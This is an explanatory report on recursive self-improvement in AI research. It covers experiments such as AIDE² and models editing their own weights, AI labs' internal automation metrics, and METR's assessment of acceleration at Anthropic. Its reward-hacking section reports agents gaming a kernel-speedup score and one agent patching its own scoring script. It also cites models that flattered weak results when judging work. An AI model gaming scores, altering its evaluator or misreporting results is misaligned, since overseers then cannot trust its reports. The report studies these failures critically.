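Weco AI, a company that makes AI research agents, built AIDE², a system aimed more directly at research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a program for training a model, on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent, and the system keeps the rewrite if the new agent's work scores higher on hidden data.

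AIDE² ran for eight days without human help, tried 99 rewrites of a research agent and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two other full runs kept two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that were not used to select the rewrites, including one on weather forecasting. However, an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on two of the four.

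Some of the changes were sensible engineering. The original agent always tried to improve its best solution so far, while the final one divided its effort among five strategies. The final agent also worked from short summaries instead of a project's full history, which made its prompts about one-fiftieth as long on two of the benchmarks.

Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. But Weco's human-built production agent did the rewriting throughout the eight-day run. By the stricter swapped-improver test, the run was repeated optimisation by a fixed improver.

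The team then ran the swapped-improver test, which they called the "ignition test". Every run started from the code of the self-improved agent from step 47. In three runs that agent rewrote the code for 50 steps, and in three others the production agent did. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the self-improved agent and 0.782 with the production agent. Grades approached their final level after about 20 steps with the self-improved agent and about 40 with the production agent, which could mean that the self-improved agent works faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because grades varied between runs and each agent had only three runs.

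Both averages are also very close to the 0.778 that the original run reached. The tasks, or the small model that powered the research agents, may have left little room for further gains. In that case, even a much better improver would probably not have scored much higher, and a more informative test would use harder tasks as well as more runs.

### A model that edits its own weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² changed only the code around a model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model access to its own 27 billion weights but blocked ordinary training. In each session, the model saw its results on practice mathematics problems. It could write code to inspect and change its weights, and could run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare the edited version with the original. One tool let it choose a pattern in the network's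 internal activity and weaken the part of a layer's output that matched it.

The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The original model often failed because it ran out of space before finishing, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edited model failed this way less often, so the edit probably fixed a fault rather than teaching the model much new mathematics. Even so, the model found the fix itself, and it requires no extra computation for later answers.

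Larger models seem to be better at modifying themselves. Of three smaller models in the same family, one made no edit and the other two made edits that broke them. The nine-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. If they are right, frontier models might be much better at it, but four models from one family are too few to show a general trend.

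Fan and colleagues' experiment doesn't test recursion, because every session began from the original weights, so an edited model never made the next edit. They report that accuracy rose without ever falling over eight sessions, but the model withdrew its edit in five of them. If the sessions were independent, the accuracies of the three remaining edits would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

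In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model writes a program that edits its own weights. The edit is kept or discarded depending on how the edited model does on a hidden set of problems, and the improved model then writes the next program. To test whether the improved model is also better at making improvements, researchers would need to have the original model edit the improved weights too, and compare the gains.

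### People still define "better"

In each of these experiments, people decided what counted as an improvement, which can take a lot of work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months uncovering hidden constraints on their problems and working out which scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions.

The need for a score also affects where people build such loops. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) found that more than two-thirds of the self-improving systems it surveyed check their work against a target that a machine can verify. Across 22 fields, whether a field had a loop depended on whether such a check existed, not on the models' skill in that field.

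In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu rank the available checks from most to least reliable: formal proofs, running the code, the verdict of another AI model, and a model's confidence in its own answer. The strongest self-improvement results rely on the checks near the top, though this is a pattern they noticed, not a measured law. In one experiment they cite, models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount that changed between revisions fell by 55 per cent, and a single outside check in the third round restarted progress.

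Even a perfectly reliable check can't reveal that a system is pursuing the wrong goal. A laboratory's agents might spend a year speeding up one kind of network, with their scores rising throughout, while a rival finds a better kind. Chen, Wang and Qu call this "frame lock-in". It is especially hard to detect from inside a loop, because every score the loop produces measures progress toward the existing goal.

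Novikov and colleagues expect these limits to ease as the value of good scoring functions becomes clear and people build them for more problems. Others are trying to improve the evaluator along with the system it scores, for example by having AI write new tests as it writes new code. Chen, Wang and Qu found at least five separate lines of work doing this in 2026.

A-Evolve-Training is a system that spent several weeks post-training a 30-billion-parameter model with no human in the loop. The model came eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while its external results stayed flat, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. An automated laboratory needs this ability, but the system could detect the problem only because it had an external score for comparison, and people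 had set the objective. Nobody has yet shown that a loop can keep its internal scoring reliable without a similar outside check.

### Scores that rise without real gains

A system that optimises a score may find ways to raise it without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents for this by having them speed up kernels, then checking whether the gains survived when the kernels ran inside real training programs. The original agent hacked the score in 55 per cent of cases, the final agent in 32 per cent and the production agent in 39 per cent. The fall between the original and final agents is encouraging because the loop had never selected for honesty. But there were only 38 cases, so the gap between the final and production agents amounts to about three cases.

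The final agent also patched one task's scoring script, which had crashed whenever a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, which seems fair. But it could have raised the agent's grade on that task without improving its research, and an agent that can patch its scorer could make changes that are harder to justify. The results on outside benchmarks are therefore more convincing than the rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

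The risk is greater when a model judges its own work, because it tends to repeat its mistakes when judging. Chen, Wang and Qu describe training methods that reward confident answers and so reinforce the errors a model is surest about. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can also lose the rarer patterns in the original data, a process known as model collapse. Optimists reply that developers can prevent this by mixing in real data and outside checks. The survey broadly agrees, but notes that nobody knows how much outside information is needed.

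### The cost of checking

Testing an improvement can cost far more than proposing it. In AIDE², testing each proposed rewrite meant running an entire research agent on a set of tasks several times. The results were still noisy, so a useless rewrite could score well by luck and become the starting point for all later ones. To save money, Zhang and colleagues first tested each new agent on ten tasks, then tested only the promising ones on more, up to 200.

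Testing whether one improver is better than another takes even more computation, because each data point requires a complete run of the loop. Suppose, as an invented example, that final grades typically vary by 0.01 between runs, and that the new improver is really better by 0.005. Researchers would need about 63 runs with each improver to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. AIDE² took eight days for 99 rewrites, so a 50-step run would take about four days, and all 126 runs would take about 500 days. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

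Srikanth and colleagues see it as an advantage that automated loops shift part of the bottleneck from expert engineers to compute, which a company can buy. They also found that a cheap model did as well as more expensive ones on their selection tasks, which kept testing costs down. Testing changes to a frontier model's pretraining offers fewer such savings.

The number of runs needed also grows with the square of the precision required, so if the difference between two improvers halves, researchers need four times as many runs to detect it. A loop with shrinking gains would need more and more runs to check, while one that was accelerating rapidly would produce differences large enough to see in a handful of runs.

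## What AI companies report about their own research work

The self-modifying systems in these experiments worked on small problems that could be scored automatically. Only the companies that build frontier models can see how much AI contributes to building them, so outsiders depend on what those companies choose to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both released internal figures in 2026, and Google has made broader statements. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, some observers take the use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

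### Who writes the code

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts lines of production code that it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrected a post that had mistaken this share of code for a share of staff.

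The amount of code has grown too. The typical Anthropic engineer merged about the same number of lines per day from 2021 to 2024, then more in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. An October securities filing, covered by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level and Claude's share of the code in September at over 90 per cent.

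These figures look odd when combined. If Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent of an eightfold output, the code not credited to Claude was still 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. If it wrote 90 per cent of a 45-fold output, the remainder was 4.5 times the 2024 total. Engineers now spend much of their time directing and reviewing, so they are very unlikely to be writing four times as much code by hand. Either Claude's real share is well above 90 per cent, or the filing counts code differently from the earlier essay. With a 45-fold output, Claude's share would have to be about 98 per cent for handwritten code to stay at its 2024 level.

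The bigger problem is that lines of code measure only how much is written. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When code becomes easier to produce, people ask for code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work. The fixes were useful, but no company would have assigned someone to them for four years, so the estimate doesn't mean that Anthropic's next model arrived four years sooner.

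In August, partway through the quarter with the 45-fold figure, Anthropic published a risk report on its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is compatible with the 45-fold figure. If writing code used to take two-fifths of the time on a research project, cutting that time to zero would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

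### Successful sessions and slow reviewers

Anthropic also tracks whether Claude completes the work that staff give it. A Claude model reads the record of each coding session and counts the session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

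One of these problems arose when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little other information. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. No benchmark includes a live fault in the systems that train frontier models, so examples like this are among the most valuable evidence the companies publish.

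The 76 per cent figure is harder to interpret. The mix of tasks changes over time, as Anthropic acknowledges, and staff may have learned which problems to hand over. The measure also depends on users noticing mistakes. If an engineer overlooks a bug, the record contains no correction, and the session can count as a success. Engineers are more likely to miss bugs as they have more code to check and less time for each change.

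Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the company merges it. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Expert engineers had missed those bugs. However, people had written the code in that test. When Claude writes the code as well, it may have trouble spotting the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, and a test on old human-written code can't measure how often that happens.

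Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on how good Claude's code is. Many think it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Once Claude's code is as good as human code, Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it. Review would then limit development if people couldn't check code as fast as Claude writes it. The company has a similar problem outside engineering, where staff working with AI now produce more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. Choosing among them takes research judgement, which Anthropic still considers a human strength.

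### How Anthropic arrived at 26 per cent

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, a more direct measure of how much of this work AI does. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure on 17 September. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, described the method.

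Anthropic extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was.

The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At the levels in between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. IT之家 compares the scale to the levels used for self-driving cars. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it can do most of the work from a high-level prompt while people only supervise.

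By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, so it collaborated without leading in roughly two-thirds. None of the work reached AL5, so by its own index Anthropic is some way from having AI fully build its successor.

Claude can "lead" a task in Anthropic's sense after a person has decided that the task is worth doing. By the same standard, a builder who puts up a house from the owner's brief would score AL4. The word "leads" can mislead because the head of a research project usually decides what the project is for.

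The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent may exaggerate how suddenly AI's role grew, because a task counts as AI-led only once AI's share of the work crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold were 75 per cent of a task's steps, and AI did 70 per cent of the steps in every task in February and 80 per cent in August. The index would jump from zero to 100 per cent, although AI's share of the steps had risen by only 10 percentage points.

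The meaning of 26 per cent also depends on how much each task counts. If the 378 finest categories counted equally, Claude would lead about 98 of them, and cleaning a data file might count as much as choosing the design of the next model. Weighting them by hours of work would give a different result, and weighting them by importance would require someone to judge importance. Drawing the tasks from written records also probably favours work that people write down. A researcher who drops a bad idea after talking to a colleague may save a month's work and leave no record of it.

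A separate Claude gives the ratings so that no model scores its own account of the work, but two models from the same family may miss the same problems. Epoch AI's tests give some reason for concern, since models preferred their own output to better human work and wrote reports that made weak results look good.

Anthropic has had some success checking this kind of judgement. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and classified the work, and Anthropic compared the model's labels with automatic records of what happened. In more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, the records showed code changes. But no comparable record shows whether Claude led a task or merely helped with it. Checking the 26 per cent would require people, preferably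 from outside the company, to rate a sample of the same tasks.

A consistent bias in the rater would affect February and August alike, so it can't easily explain so large a rise. The index is good evidence that Anthropic's staff handed many more whole tasks to AI over that period, but much weaker evidence that the share is close to a quarter.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a set of internal measurements and defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

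Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI judged its success by its own metrics. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, which makes the goal much easier to meet. A system that finished only one in five three-day tasks could qualify. According to the figure Udinmwen reported, OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks. An employer would expect a human intern to succeed more often, although a human intern can't take on a hundred tasks at once.

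OpenAI's most quoted figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. The company counts every eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday. Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than humans worked.

This doesn't mean that agents do three-quarters of the research. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total. But agents often work faster than people, so a successful agent-workday may equal several human days of coding. The figure reliably shows that the company's use of agents has grown, and it shows very little about how much the company gained from them.

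Use also varies widely among staff. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median user in its research organisation consumes more than $600 of AI computation a day, and the user at the 90th percentile consumes more than $7,000. At the $150 an hour that METR used for a researcher's labour, $600 would pay for four hours of human work and $7,000 for almost 47. A few heavy users running many agents at once could therefore account for much of the total. OpenAI also calls anyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

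In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI's supply of compute also grew a lot over that period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI acknowledges this, and the published data don't separate the effect of agents from the effect of more compute.

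The drop in OpenAI researchers' requests for help from colleagues is more modest evidence, but more convincing. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't know of any other channel that has taken over the questions. Researchers had no reason to ask for less help just to make AI look good. They probably asked less because the agents were answering their questions.

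### Planning and interventions

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using another Epoch AI scheme, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. All the categories had grown by August, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still "a minimal fraction" of the output.

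This comparison is less informative than it seems because OpenAI measured the output in tokens. A decision to abandon a research programme fits in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may run to thousands of lines, so planning would take up a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found that users in general divide the work similarly. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

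Agents also need human help during tasks. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

This need for help is a serious obstacle to agents building their successors on their own. If an agent needs a researcher's help once or twice in a day's work, the researcher has to follow the work closely enough to notice when. On a project made of twenty tasks of that length, the agent would almost certainly need help somewhere. However, the figure covers six months in which agents improved, so they may have needed help less often by the end. OpenAI also doesn't distinguish between rescuing a failing project and answering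 a quick question.

The two companies' success rates aren't comparable because Anthropic counts a session as successful only if the agent needed no corrections, while OpenAI counts successes that involved interventions. If agents completed 70 out of 100 tasks but needed help on 40 of those 70, OpenAI's method would give a success rate of 70 per cent, while Anthropic's could give one as low as 30 per cent.

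OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain. This could make the agents look better at research than they are, because the uncertain cases include many of the important ones, such as an experiment that finished properly but may have tested the wrong thing. The exclusion is reasonable for coding, where a program either runs or fails.

### Google's account of Gemini

Google's strongest claim came from Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice-president at Google DeepMind. In an interview published in November 2026, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The interview was with the Financial Times, according to Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste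 språng* (2026). By then, Google DeepMind had released four Gemini models within a few months.

The claim is easy to misread because it uses "recursive self-improvement" in a broad sense. The News International describes AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. Under Anthropic's stricter definition, such help would not count as recursive self-improvement.

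Kavukcuoglu is in a good position to know what made Gemini better, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement. Four releases in quick succession could also result from more chips, a larger staff or a decision to release smaller updates more often. Google DeepMind measured a 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time from AlphaEvolve's kernel. Many such gains could add up to a major factor, and agents have improved a great deal since then, but outsiders can't judge without a list of the gains.

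Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. The importance of this depends on whether the agents choose the experiments or only schedule ones that people have approved. It could be an important step, since allocating compute is part of choosing a research direction. But it could also be routine, like AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines, which already influences how Google uses its data centres without determining which research is worth doing.

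Google also says that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code, up from 25 per cent in October 2024 and 50 per cent in autumn 2025, and that human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google also reported that agents and developers had together completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. These figures cover all of Google, including the many teams that aren't involved in building AI models, so the gap between Google's 75 per cent and Anthropic's 90 doesn't show that Google DeepMind has automated less of its research.

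### Money and outside checks

All three companies have a financial interest in these claims. In *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, calls recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on data centres. Investors who believe AI will soon improve itself have a reason to keep paying for chips. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a post about how customers can spend more on AI as they find more value in it. Anthropic sells the Claude models whose work it measures.

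Anthropic's code counts are probably accurate as counts, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a securities filing. A company's interests are more likely to influence which numbers it publishes and what it calls them. For example, a company with twenty internal measures can accurately report only the five that rose fastest. Companies may also want to play down automation, for example if they expect it to bring stricter regulation, so the bias can go in either direction.

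For this reason, findings that make a company's product look less capable deserve extra weight. OpenAI had no commercial motive to publish how often people had to intervene, and Anthropic had none to write that its research was less than twice as fast. Automatic records, such as running time and merged code, are more trustworthy than a model's judgment of whether a session succeeded, but they mostly measure activity. A company can log every experiment its agents run, but it may take months to learn which experiments improved the next model.

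Outside reviewers can correct some of this if companies let them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's case in its February 2026 risk report. METR doubted the evidence from staff surveys because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated, a mistake Anthropic could have made even with perfect data. But the review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic has since released several stronger ones.

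OpenAI thinks the law should require frontier companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Common definitions would make that progress much easier to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI both already borrow from Epoch AI, but Anthropic rates tasks by who leads them, while OpenAI counts the tokens its agents produce, so their measurements can't be compared directly.

Published research can partly show whether the activity is producing results. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR examined the public record of algorithmic optimisation and found no appreciable acceleration yet. METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle", partly because AI companies had so often announced that their own tools were finding efficiencies. The companies may be keeping their best discoveries private, or the efficiencies may be real but too small to change the overall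 trend.

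## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

Code counts and agent-hours measure the work that goes into AI research, but they don't show whether models are improving faster. Even if they are, AI may not be the cause, because a company's progress can also speed up when it hires well or finds a better way to train models.

### Fourteen points a year

The pace of AI progress is usually measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, so a developer whose algorithms never improved would have to multiply its training compute by almost nine every year to keep up.

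That trend began with a speed-up. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best scores had started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The rate had been roughly constant until then, and it stayed roughly constant at the new level. Nobody credited AI agents with the speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to have caused it.

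Scores rose sharply again in November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Five points is more than four months of progress at the usual rate, and the new score is above the earlier trend. But new models arrive irregularly and some will always score above the trend, so it is too early to say that the trend has changed.

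### A jump or a steeper slope

Much of the argument about a new acceleration started with Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 153 in February 2026, and Mythos Preview scored roughly 161 two months later. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

Measuring the speed-up requires choosing when the faster period began, and Anthropic tried more than one date. If it began with Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times as fast. In the second case, the faster period covers only about two months, and one strong model accounts for most of the speed-up.

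Fitting a line can also make a one-off jump look like a faster trend. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, plus a single jump of 6 points in the middle of the second year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year rises at about 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the old rate, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump at Mythos Preview. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change.

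Scores for Anthropic's unreleased models make that position hard to defend, because they kept rising faster than the old trend after the jump. How much faster is unclear. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same models, in which case their scores add little independent evidence.

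### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, made the scores for unreleased models public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work in detail. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

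METR measured the pace with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could first use it, so even models that Anthropic never released had a date. In METR's main analysis, scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how much harder some benchmark tasks are than others. A rise from 60 to 90 per cent on a hard test is a bigger improvement if the last tasks are much harder than the rest. Under different assumptions the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks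 are also close to saturated. The best models get nearly everything right, so the tests can no longer separate them well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, the 1.9 is an overestimate.

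In METR's overall assessment, which draws on more than the benchmarks, most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. This range is very wide, from a good year for one company to a change in the outlook for the whole industry.

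Readers can't narrow the uncertainty themselves, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

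METR's independence therefore matters. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. But Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also depends on companies' goodwill for future access, and Anthropic invited METR to make this assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public.

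None of this gives a strong reason to distrust the headline figure, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how to describe the company's pace. The bigger weakness is that outsiders can't test its reasoning, especially about what caused the speed-up.

### What one person gains

If AI is the cause of faster progress, it should be making individual researchers much more productive, and METR has tried to measure that several times. In its best-known study, in early 2025, it gave 16 open-source developers a series of programming tasks and randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. METR's Thomas Kwa recalls that the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent, when it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. They were using models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and part of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, so that result is now mainly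 of historical interest. Their overestimate of about 40 percentage points is still relevant, because most of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR's second trial, in late 2025, could not fairly compare work with and without AI because developers had become reluctant to work without it. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do unaided, and one finished none of them. Their reluctance is still a sign that AI had become useful. METR's later pilot with a fine-tuning script avoided the problem by giving everyone an AI.

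METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately about speed and value, and published their answers in May 2026. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard may save days of programming, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, their median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents estimated that the increase had been 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected it to be 2.5 times by March 2027.

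Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also include too many enthusiasts.

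Staff at Anthropic gave much higher figures. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees on Slack about working with Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was a fourfold gain in output. Its previous polls had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. By October, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put the gain from the most capable internal model at about 12 times on average. Brinsa notes that METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

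### From faster work to faster progress

A fourfold or twelvefold gain for each researcher would not make the company's models improve four or twelve times as fast. Part of the reason is Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 hours for everything else and 50/8, or about 6, for coding. The total is 56 hours, so the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the overall speed-up is

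1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Speed-up where AI helps | Overall, if AI helps with 50% of the work | Overall, if AI helps with 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 times | 1.8 times | 4.7 times |
| 20 times | 1.9 times | 6.9 times |
| No limit | 2 times | 10 times |

Once AI is eight times faster at coding, further gains in coding speed achieve very little, and extending its help to the other half of the job, including planning and analysis, achieves far more.

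Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may write more code when coding becomes easier. In July 2026 Kwa used this idea to estimate the gain implied by Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output of code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers are using code to replace some of their other work.

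Kwa's basic model multiplies code and other work together, each with an exponent equal to its old share of the researcher's time. If coding took half the time, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. Kwa prefers an estimate of about 2.5, which allows for AI helping less with the most important code. If AI also writes almost twice as many lines for the same job, as METR's 2025 trial suggested it might, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Other researchers at METR disagree with these assumptions. Much of the extra code may also be barely useful, which would lower the estimate further.

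The remaining step is from the researcher to the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety group, starts with the strongest reading of the fourfold claim. On that reading, AI is worth as much as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings at four times the normal speed. Even so, researchers still need compute for their experiments. Redwood assumes that algorithmic progress grows with labour to the power 0.55 if that compute is fixed, which gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1. It also attributes about a third of all progress to bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The overall pace is then

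⅔ × 2.1 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

times what it would be without AI. The exponent is a guess. Redwood thinks 0.3 and 0.7 are somewhat plausible too, and those values would put the overall speed-up at 1.3 and 2.1.

Redwood doubted that the fourfold gain was real in this sense. The author's best guess was 1.55 times, which would speed up progress by less than a fifth under the same formula. A true fourfold gain would have cut the author's median estimate of the wait for an automated coder from four years to about 1.3 years. It would also fit badly with Anthropic's statement at the time that the effect on its overall progress was much less than a doubling.

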